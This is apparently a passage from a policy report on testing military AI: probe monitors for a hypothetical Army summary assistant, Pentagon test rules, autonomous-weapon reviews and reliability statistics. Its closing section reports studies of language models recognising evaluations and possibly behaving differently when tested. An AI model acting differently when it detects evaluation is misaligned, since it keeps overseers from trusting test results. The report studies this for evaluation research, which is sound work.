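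The map helped the testers choose which pictures to take. It also took little computing time, because they used it on so few pictures. Tools of this kind may need 1,000 or more altered copies of each picture, according to OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*. At 1,000 copies per picture and 50 copies a second, 40 pictures take about 13 minutes, but 10,000 would take more than two days.

### The assistant's moving trucks

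In the main example, testers have collected 60 trial summaries in which the assistant describes parked trucks as moving. The laboratory has already fitted its monitor to the contractor's language model.

The Department of Defense guidebook lists possible causes of such failures: unrepresentative data, a flawed decision process in the model, wrong information reaching the model, poor integration with the rest of the system, and problems in how people use it. Only some of these are inside the model, so testers who start by examining its internal activity may miss the cause.

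The monitor flags 42 of the 60 false statements and misses 18. The testers suspect from this split that there are two faults, and check the logs for the exact text the model received. In 38 of the flagged cases, the contractor's software had cut off a long report before the sentence that said the trucks were parked. In 16 of the missed cases, the whole report had arrived but contained the abbreviation "vic", short for "in the vicinity of". Six cases fit neither pattern.

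The testers then rerun the summaries, ten times for each report:

| Change to the input | Runs | False movement before | False movement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the missing sentence | 380 | 266 | 19 |
| Replace "vic" with "near" | 160 | 96 | 8 |

As a check, they also make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing a report's number, and the error rate stays about the same. The contractor can now repair the code that cuts off reports and give the model a list of military abbreviations. Neither fix requires changing the model's weights.

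There were only 60 cases, so a patient tester could have found both faults without the monitor by reading all the logs. The reruns established the causes, and they required only ordinary use of the assistant.

The monitor is more useful for choosing what to read next. Suppose the trials have produced 20,000 statements and the analysts have time to check 500. They could check the 350 with the highest scores and 150 chosen at random. If 2% of the statements are unsupported, the random group will contain only about three, while the high-scoring group should contain many more if the monitor works at all. The analysts still need the random group because the monitor tends to miss errors like those with "vic". It is also the only group they can use to estimate how common errors are, although 150 statements are too few for a good estimate.

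It is harder to compare versions of a language model with a probe than to compare versions of an image classifier with saliency maps. The covering method works on any classifier, so testers can apply the same procedure to the old version and the new one. In *Xaitk-Saliency*, Hu, Tunison and colleagues give model comparison as one of two example uses of their software. The laboratory's probe, however, changes with the language model. If the probe flags fewer statements from the new version, the model may have improved or the probe may have got worse, and people have to label statements from both versions to find out which.

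### Toolkits for testers

Military programs have often built their own AI test tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. The CDAO created the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to provide shared software. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists several JATIC tools. Terminus divides data into training, validation and test sets, RealLabel uses a model's predictions to find probable labelling errors, and Gradient turns results into standard PowerPoint reports. Testers without their own platform can use RAVEN. JATIC also includes Kitware's saliency package from the XAI program.

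The tools share an interface called MAITE, a set of common formats for models, datasets and measurements. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* explains that the interface is necessary because open-source test tools support different software frameworks and kinds of data. Another program, *Checkmaite*, lets analysts run many of the tests for image classification and object detection from one place.

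JATIC is one of several such efforts. A group from the Army and Carnegie Mellon University (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework with its own software, MLTE, for evaluating machine learning models and systems. Kitware is developing a toolkit for generative AI called MAGNET, according to the company's page *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*.

JATIC seems to have no public list of conditions for joining, but the existing tools give a fair idea of what a university would have to provide.

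Kitware's *JATIC*, a page of technical documentation, describes two ways of making the saliency package work with MAITE. Kitware could replace the package's own interface or add a wrapper that translates between the package and MAITE. A wrapper leaves the original code unchanged, but someone has to update the wrapper when the package or MAITE changes.

According to JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*, MAITE is for supervised machine learning, in which every test example has a correct answer. An assistant that writes free text fits this poorly. The invented monitor fits better because it is a classifier and analysts have labelled each statement as supported or unsupported. But it needs the language model's internal activity, so a simple wrapper would not be enough. The laboratory could package the model and the monitor together, so that the test software supplies reports and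 a statement and gets back a score.

The documentation should enable a tester who has never met the developers to install the monitor, run an example and recognise a wrong result. It should also list the models the laboratory has tried the monitor on and the errors the monitor is known to miss.

**Security approval.** The official responsible for a classified network's security has to authorise the tool before anyone installs it there. The laboratory can help by listing every outside library, fixing the version of each one and removing any step that needs the internet. Research code often includes such steps. A published example that combines two of the JATIC tools downloads its model and pictures from the public website Hugging Face, as Kitware notes in the instructions.

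A tool needs a maintainer. The project page for Kitware's *XAITK-Saliency* lists a product owner, a maintainer, a deputy maintainer and a program representative from MITRE. Kitware (2024) reports that it won a $2.2 million contract in November 2024 to continue work on this toolkit and one other. A professor with one graduate student can't offer the same support, so a university would probably do better to partner with a company that already maintains a JATIC tool.

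### Policies for the costliest programs

A good toolkit is of little use if testers get involved only after the contractor has finished the design. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly as a design develops, use digital twins (virtual copies of the product), and regularly collect user feedback. In December 2025, GAO reported that the policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but the policies for major capability acquisition and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

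Officials at nearly half of the eight programs GAO also reviewed said they hadn't asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, and some had formed their test team only after writing it. Because the strategy shapes the contract, testers of an AI component in a new aircraft, for example, may discover too late that nobody asked the contractor for access to the model's internal activity.

The invented assistant is on the software pathway, so Pentagon policy already requires its test strategy to explain how testing will be iterative. The Army's test policy is less helpful because it dates from 2018, before the current pathways existed.

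GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have required the Navy's testers to plan for continuous user feedback through formal agreements. The Navy replied that its policy already called for collaboration with the fleet. GAO's web page for the report gives the same totals but swaps the responses of the Air Force and the Pentagon's central test offices. In the report, the Air Force accepted its three recommendations in full and the test offices accepted theirs in part.

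All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026. The central offices and the Air Force planned to revise their test policies by the end of 2026, and the Army by the end of 2027. The Navy also gave the end of 2027 as the date for two of its recommendations, but gave no date for the one it had rejected. The Pentagon expected to finish revising the acquisition policies by January 2028. Until then, whether testers are involved early in the largest programs will depend mostly on the program manager.

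### Whether this is the easiest way in

Developmental testing looks like the easiest place for an interpretability method to enter a military program, because a method can be useful to engineers there even if it is often wrong. Suppose they need ten days on average to find the cause of a fault. A diagnostic tool suggests causes that are right 30% of the time, and each suggestion takes half a day to check. If the engineers check three independent suggestions, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. On average they then need at most 1.5 days plus 34% of ten days, which is about five days, or half the time they would need without the tool.

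A wrong diagnosis usually does little harm at this stage, because the repair doesn't work and the engineers try something else. A partly correct diagnosis is more dangerous. If the Army's testers had found only the cut-off reports, fixing those would have sharply reduced the error rate, and the testers might have stopped looking before they found the trouble with abbreviations.

Success at diagnosis also doesn't show that a tool is fit to support approval. The engineers started with a known fault and checked each suggestion by experiment. An official who approves a system wants to know about faults that nobody has seen, and has no list of them to check the tool against. A laboratory's engineers could find a monitor useful without the laboratory knowing how often it misses an error. The laboratory would need separate evidence for that, including independent data from operational testing and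 accreditation of the tool for the purpose.

The claim that developmental testing is the easiest entry point is well supported for image tools, because JATIC offers shared formats and the covering method needs no access to a model's internals. The claim is weaker for a monitor that reads a language model's internal activity, because the guidebook barely covers generative AI, the shared interface doesn't suit free text, and government testers may wait a long time for the contractor's data. The contractor's own test engineers already have the logs and code, so they are probably the laboratory's best first users if the model's developer will supply the internal activity.

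## Operational testing: judging the system in realistic use

While developmental testers look for what is wrong with a system, operational testers find out whether a unit does its job better with the system than without it, regardless of what happens inside the model.

Testing against the specification and operational testing can reach opposite results. Suppose the invented assistant meets a specification that requires source reports to support 98% of its statements. In the operational test, the analysts don't trust the summaries, so they reread all the reports and save no time. An assistant that reached only 96% would fail the specification, but it might still help the unit if its errors were in places analysts always check.

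### Legal basis and independence

Congress created the operational test office in 1983. The office's main law, section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, and no other official may review or approve the report first. The director sends an annual report to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, and the Secretary may add comments but can't withhold it. The law also bars the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice, so the official who judges a system isn't also in charge of developing it.

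Section 4171 has two rules that affect interpretability research. A major program must complete an operational test, and an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or program documents doesn't count. A vendor therefore can't substitute a report on its model's internals for a trial with soldiers. The director also may not hire people who helped develop a system as advisers on its test, unless the director states in writing that there are enough safeguards to keep their advice impartial. This would normally exclude the university laboratory that built the invented monitor. The rule is sensible, but the office would have to find other experts on probes, and there are few of them.

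By law, the director can see any Pentagon records and data that the director considers necessary. This right doesn't cover data that a company never handed over, so if the contract gives the Army no access to a model's internal activity, the director can't demand it either.

The law that bars full production before an operational test applies to major programs, and the assistant would be far too small to count as one. Pentagon policy would require its operational test instead, and officials can change or waive a policy more easily than a law.

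### The verdicts

Operational testers reach separate verdicts on effectiveness, suitability and survivability. For weapons, they also assess lethality.

| Verdict | What testers want to know | Evidence in the assistant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Can typical users accomplish the mission with the system? | Whether a commander's staff draws the right conclusions from the summaries |
| Suitability | Can the unit keep the system in use, given its reliability, upkeep, training and ease of use? | How often the assistant is unavailable, how long a new analyst needs to learn it, who retrains the monitor |
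| Survivability | Does the system withstand attack and harsh conditions? | Whether the assistant still works on a damaged network or after someone has tampered with the incoming reports |

A monitor that catches errors but needs a specialist to refit it every four months can improve the verdict on the assistant's effectiveness but worsen the verdict on its suitability.

### Manual 5000.101

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of AI and took effect on 9 December 2024. It applies to every acquisition pathway and to highly classified programs. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers, because test methods for it are the most mature.

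The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This excludes the assistant's language model, everything on GenAI.mil that writes text, and many systems that learn to steer vehicles by trial and error. The operational test office said it would update the manual when procedures for these types matured. It is unclear whether it has, so a program manager should check the Pentagon's directives website for a newer version before relying on the exclusion.

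The manual's glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which exactly describes the assistant's error. Test plans must also account for conditions that could cause hallucinations. The office evidently knew of the problem but had no settled procedure for it.

The assistant must still undergo operational testing despite the exclusion, because the general test instruction applies to it. But the exclusion leaves Army testers with no official AI procedures for the language model, so they must write their own. The monitor's probe learns from labelled examples, so testers could reasonably apply the manual to the monitor, even though it doesn't cover the model being monitored.

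**Datasets.** The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | In the monitor's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developer and testers | Statements used to fit the probe's weights |
| Validation | Check the learning and adjust settings | Developer and testers | Statements used to choose the layer and threshold |
| Test | Measure the finished model's abilities and limits | Developer and testers | The part the laboratory held back |
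| Independent test | Measure performance in operational conditions | Testers only | Reports from another exercise, which neither the laboratory nor the contractor has seen |

The first three datasets can all come from the same collection, but the independent set must not share any examples with them. It must represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those used in defense planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. It should also include conditions absent from the training data. For the assistant, testers might add reports with wrong dates, duplicates, and contradictory accounts of the same event.

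A developer that has seen the test questions can unintentionally fit its system to them. Testers also reveal part of the test whenever they explain a failure. If they tell the laboratory that the monitor misses statements with a certain abbreviation, the laboratory will fix that, and the next score on the same reports will be too high. The manual provides for adding reports to the independent set over time, which helps. But somebody has to label the new reports, and for the assistant that means cleared analysts who already have several hundred reports a day to read.

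**Access.** Under the Department of Defense manual, the program manager must ensure that testers have access to training data and technical specifications. Testers are also supposed to advise on contract terms that would give them access to the developer's computing environment, its training methods, and the architecture and weights (trained parameters) of its models. Few developers of commercial language models would agree to these terms, and because of the exclusion, nobody has to ask them to. Still, a program manager negotiating for access to a model's internal activity can point out that Pentagon policy already calls for much broader access to other kinds of AI.

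Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it. They have to consider the consequences of errors and any changes from compressing the model or converting it to run on different hardware. They should therefore run the monitor with the exact copy of the language model that the unit will use.

### Interpretability as a property to evaluate

The manual treats interpretability, along with safety and security, as one of the properties that inform the verdicts on effectiveness and suitability. It defines interpretability as "the degree to which decisions made by the model can be interpreted by humans". This makes it a quality that a system has to some degree, whereas researchers use the word for a set of methods. The manual gives no scale or minimum for interpretability and no way to measure it.

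Its measures of how people and machines work together are more concrete. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Because these measures test users, a circuit graph that satisfies a researcher helps here only if an analyst can use it under realistic working conditions, including when tired.

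A test agency could measure this by giving analysts 50 summaries with their sources and a few minutes for each, and asking them to mark the statements they expect to be wrong. A second group of similar skill would do the same with the monitor's flags visible. If the second group predicts the errors better, the monitor has made the assistant easier to interpret in the manual's sense. Testers shouldn't rely on asking analysts whether the flags helped, because people may like explanations that don't improve their work, as DARPA's XAI program suggested.

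The manual also requires programs to show that they follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One principle is that a system be "governable", meaning that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves. A monitor that flags false statements is evidence for the first requirement. To meet the second, the system must have a switch, and testers have to see a trained user operate it.

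### Testing the monitor as a component

Suppose the Army tests the assistant during a 20-day exercise. Two teams of analysts receive the same reports and the same draft summary each morning. One team has the monitor on odd days and the other on even days, so a difference in skill between the teams doesn't distort the comparison. Test staff scripted the events, so they know what is true.

The 20 drafts contain 800 statements, 16 of which have no support in the reports. The monitor flags 12 of those 16, along with 40 supported statements.

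| Result over 20 days | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements that analysts caught | 5 | 10 |
| Unsupported statements that reached the commander | 11 | 6 |
| Sound statements that analysts removed by mistake | 2 | 9 |
| Average time to check a summary | 25 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Summaries too late for the morning briefing | 1 | 4 |
| Staff decisions that were right, out of 60 | 48 | 49 |

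The monitor missed four unsupported statements. Analysts working without it found two of the four, but analysts working with it found none, because they had come to treat unflagged statements as safe. A laboratory test would record the four misses but would not show that the monitor had made analysts less careful.

**False alarms.** Analysts took four to five minutes to check each flag. When they were short of time, some deleted flagged statements without checking them, which removed seven more sound statements from the summaries. Omitting a true report can mislead a commander as badly as including a false one. How many false alarms a unit can tolerate over months of use is a separate calculation that depends on how rare real errors are.

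Even a delay of twelve minutes a day can matter, because the briefing starts at a fixed time. The flags also arrive unevenly. There may be none on a quiet day, while on a day of heavy fighting the analysts have more reports, more flags and less time. Testers should therefore include several very busy days, even if most days in the unit's calendar are quiet.

Testers should measure analysts' workload as well as their results, because analysts can keep up their results for a while by working harder. Testers can use a questionnaire after each shift and a simple second task that shows how much attention analysts have left. The Department of Defense manual provides for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, but its measure called "workload" is the amount of work the system can handle.

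**Mission results.** The monitor almost halved the number of false statements that reached the commander, but the staff made only one more correct decision in 60. Many of the false statements concerned details that didn't affect any decision, and late summaries and missing reports offset part of the gain. A difference this small could easily be chance, and 20 days are too few to show whether the monitor improves decisions.

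After this result, the Army could still consider a modified version of the monitor. It could limit the flags to statements about movement, location and casualties, or send every summary on time with unresolved flags marked in the margin. Either change might keep most of the benefit and remove most of the delay, but the testers would have to run the comparison again to find out.

A weakness of the comparison is that the team with the monitor spent 12 more minutes on each summary, so it might have caught some of the extra errors through careful reading alone. A fairer test would give the other team the same extra time. If that team then caught nine of the 16 errors, the Army could get nearly the same benefit by allowing more time for each summary, without having to maintain a probe.

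Testers should also switch the monitor off one day without telling the analysts, with exercise staff supervising, and see how long it takes anyone to notice. A failed monitor looks the same as a working one on a day without errors. A status light could solve this, and the test would show whether people look at it.

Testers can make all of these measurements without knowing what the probe responds to. This helps a test agency that has no interpretability experts, but the results apply only to conditions like those in the exercise. If the probe responds to mentions of movement, and the exercise is all about movement, the monitor may look much better than it is. Developmental testers who have found such a weakness should tell the operational testers, so that the operational test includes a few days on which the important errors concern something other than movement.

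### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

The assistant has no authority to use force, so the Pentagon's strictest rules on autonomy don't apply to it. Those rules are in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is meant to make failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons less likely and less serious. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

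Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and must go through realistic developmental and operational testing. Autonomous weapons need two further approvals from senior officials unless they are exempt.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
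| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The weapon, its controls, its procedures and the training have demonstrated it |
| Limits on engagements | The design keeps to the time and area the commander intended, or else the weapon stops or asks for more input | The weapon has shown that it does this |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have shown that the weapon is reliable, effective and suitable |
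| Operators | The design includes suitable controls | Trained operators can readily understand the weapon, see its status and switch functions on and off |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Its exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and some weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision. They also cover weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

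The directive also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Current interpretability methods can't fully explain any single decision made by a drone that recognises targets with a neural network. The directive contains no measure of how much explanation is enough, so the approving officials have to decide.

A weapon's category can depend on how the military uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If a commander or a software update removed that step, the same drone could need the senior review. Operational tests in which an operator approved each attack would provide little evidence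 of how the drone would perform once that step was removed.

Another example from the same article would make a good test case. A brigade detects a formation of enemy tanks and, 20 minutes later, sends a swarm of drones against that particular formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for each tank separately or whether the human choice of target no longer holds. Testers could at least find out what the swarm does and whether its operators expected it.

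A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That overstates what the directive requires. It requires an appropriate level of human judgement, which may come when a commander decides to launch the weapon, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by an operator. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording about an appropriate level was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

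Outsiders can't see how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

#### The pending revision

The June 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the January 2023 text seems to remain in force, although an unpublished revision is possible.

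Opinions differ on how much the rewrite matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast and remove people from decisions to kill. Michael Horowitz, whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would rather see Congress write the human role into law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense policy act on 10 June that would do some of this. The draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that operators receive adequate monitoring data and be able to intervene, and that the military record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The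 data is straightforward to record, but recording the logic of a neural network is an unsolved research problem. A contractor might satisfy the clause with a plausible written explanation that nobody has checked against the model's behaviour.

The definition of a weapon could also broaden. CSIS proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Software that chooses what a targeting officer reads might then need a review, and the hypothetical assistant could come under the directive if its summaries fed into targeting.

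### The capacity to test

The same draft act would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The office had already lost most of its civilian posts under the Secretary's May 2025 order. A June 2026 GAO audit shows where those posts went.

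| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The starting total is lower than the 126 posts that Senator Warren's office reported, perhaps because the two counts used different dates or included different staff. Both counts give 30 posts after the cut. The land warfare group, which would normally handle Army programs, lost the most posts and had regained only one by January 2026.

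The number of programs per post rose by about a quarter, from about 3.7 before the staffing cut to about 4.6 in January 2026, even though the office had also shortened its oversight list to 173 programs. These figures cover authorised civilian posts, whether or not they were filled, and exclude the front office, military staff and contractors.

The staff responsible for individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach soldiers with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Unless a weakness is documented, a unit won't know to work around it, for example by checking every statement about movement in a summary.

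A stop-work order on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the data store. The office also lost secure rooms where its staff could work on classified programs. Both problems would affect an AI test more than a test of a truck, because an AI test depends on large sets of labelled data and often on classified reports.

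Middle-tier programs have the least oversight, with only 15 of about 110 on the list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, though GAO did not report that any service had done so. GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require some form of oversight for middle-tier and classified programs.

In July 2026 the office removed its public reports from its website. Congress still receives them, but university researchers have lost the best public record of how systems fail with real users. A laboratory designing a monitor could have used the reports to learn, for instance, how often operators ignore alarms.

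#### Vacancies in the responsible-AI office

The Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's central AI office is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). At about that time the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*.

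In 2022 the Pentagon set out 64 tasks for putting its ethical principles into practice, and 29 were incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, Air Force officials building their own governance system had trouble getting other organisations' methods, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

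These vacancies affect operational testers because Manual 5000.101 requires them to assess AI systems against the five ethical principles and refers them to the Responsible AI toolkit for the details. If nobody keeps the toolkit up to date, each test agency has to decide for itself what "traceable" or "governable" means for a language model, and two agencies may judge the same model differently.

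GAO recommended that the central AI office deal with the staffing problem, define the council's roles and set its meeting schedule. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations.

### The Pentagon's reasons and its critics

The Secretary's order of May 2025 described the functions to be cut from the operational test office as redundant or not required by law. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and to get new systems to the troops faster. This argument has some merit, because the services' own agencies run the operational tests and the central office adds a second layer of review. GAO also found that the reorganisation streamlined some of the office's processes. Delay matters too, because soldiers have to fight with the old system while they wait for the new one. The drive to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release comes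 from the same reasoning.

Critics reply that a second layer is useful because it is independent. A service's test agency answers to the leaders of the service that wants the system, while the director answers to the Secretary and reports to Congress. A function also isn't redundant just because the law doesn't require it. The law may not specifically require anyone to work out how to test generative AI in the field, but until someone does, the manual will continue to exclude the kind of AI the Pentagon is buying fastest.

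Some critics also dispute that testing slows adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio, "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI." He argues that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. In the invented exercise, for example, analysts who know that the monitor misses a quarter of the errors have a reason to keep reading the statements it doesn't flag.

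The critics have the better case on AI, though this is less clear for familiar equipment. The services have decades of experience testing trucks and radios, so a smaller central office may do little harm there. They have much less experience with language models, and few people anywhere know how to judge a probe. The Army's assistant would probably not be on the oversight list, even if the list were restored to its former length, so the Army Test and Evaluation Command would have to plan the test itself. The help it would need most from the central office is a test method, and that office now has fewer people to write one.

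## What repeated trials can and cannot prove

In the hypothetical 20-day exercise, 16 of the assistant's 800 statements had no support in the reports, which is enough to give a good estimate of how often this common error occurs. The Army would worry more about a rare and serious error, such as a summary that describes an enemy attack nobody reported. Even if none of the 20 summaries contains such an error, the testers still know very little about how often it happens.

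### The 3/n limit

Suppose the assistant makes this serious error in a share p of its summaries, and an error in one summary gives no hint about the next. The chance that a single summary is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n summaries in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

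p ≈ 3/n

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials.

| Clean trials in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% (the shortcut gives 15%) |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

This bound means that if the rate were 1% or more, 300 clean trials in a row would happen at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. The probability of a low rate also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

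One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 474 trials to support the same 1% bound. If the contractor repairs the fault, the repaired assistant is strictly a new system, so the count restarts from zero.

### The reliability results of 1993

Engineers worked out the consequences of this limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that control systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. A typical target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

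Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could avoid the limit by extrapolating. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a program that has run for a certain time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if the testers know nothing else about it. A short test could justify great confidence only if the testers already had strong reasons to be confident.

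Reliability is easier to test for the assistant in one respect, because it writes only one summary a day, while a flight control program may process ten inputs a second. At one serious error in 10,000 summaries, a single unit would see one about every 27 years, although an army with 100 such units would see three or four a year. Testers can also run old reports through the assistant much faster than they originally arrived, but someone has to judge each result. At 25 minutes per summary, checking 30,000 summaries would take 12,500 hours, or about six years for one analyst.

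Adding a second safeguard does not avoid the problem either. If the model makes an error in 1% of cases and the monitor misses 1% of errors, multiplying the two rates to get one failure in 10,000 is valid only if the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's errors. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, in the invented exercise, analysts using the monitor overlooked all four of the errors it missed.

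### Why real trials prove less

The formula assumes independent trials on inputs typical of actual use, with a system that stays the same. A military test of a language model rarely meets any of these conditions.

**Correlation.** The testers could count the exercise's 800 statements as 800 trials and claim a bound of 0.4% for the serious error. But statements in the same summary share the same sources and the same events. A rough correction for this is:

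effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of statements in each summary and r is the correlation between statements in the same summary. With 40 statements per summary and r = 0.2, the 800 statements are equivalent to about 91 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3.3%.

Trials can understate how often an assistant will fail in war if they include too few of the conditions that cause errors. Suppose the assistant makes the serious error in 0.1% of summaries on quiet days and in 5% on days of heavy fighting. If 5% of the trials represent heavy fighting, the overall error rate in the test is about 0.35%, and the assistant has a 35% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. In a war where 40% of days have heavy fighting, it would then make the error about once in 50 summaries. Hidden test data doesn't solve this, because data the developer has never seen can still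 contain too few days of heavy fighting.

A failure rate is an average over inputs that arrive by chance, but an enemy who discovers which reports confuse the assistant can send more of them. A fault that affects one in 10,000 ordinary reports might then appear every day.

If a new version of the model arrives every four months, testers would need about 250 clean trials a day to reach 30,000 before the next one. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes combining evidence from contractor, developmental and operational tests, so that each group of testers can build on earlier results. This is sensible, but those results deserve full weight only if the earlier model and conditions were close to the present ones.

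### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a long clean run may say little about its behaviour in use.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each one. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

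*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or an assessment. It used questions chosen separately for each model, because a question that worked well for one could work badly for another. AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

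These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this might not consider the question unprompted, and it could also hide what it recognises. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the answers and made some real conversations look like tests. The real conversations came from public sources, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a model could tell an Army exercise from an operation. Scripted events and invented unit names might make an exercise easy to recognise.

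Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internals of six open models instead of questioning them. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an evaluator. They then tested the probe on real conversations and questions from an honesty test, where its AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers did contain such a sign.

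Low rates like these are common but not universal. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed written signs of awareness less than 5% of the time in every condition. But Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

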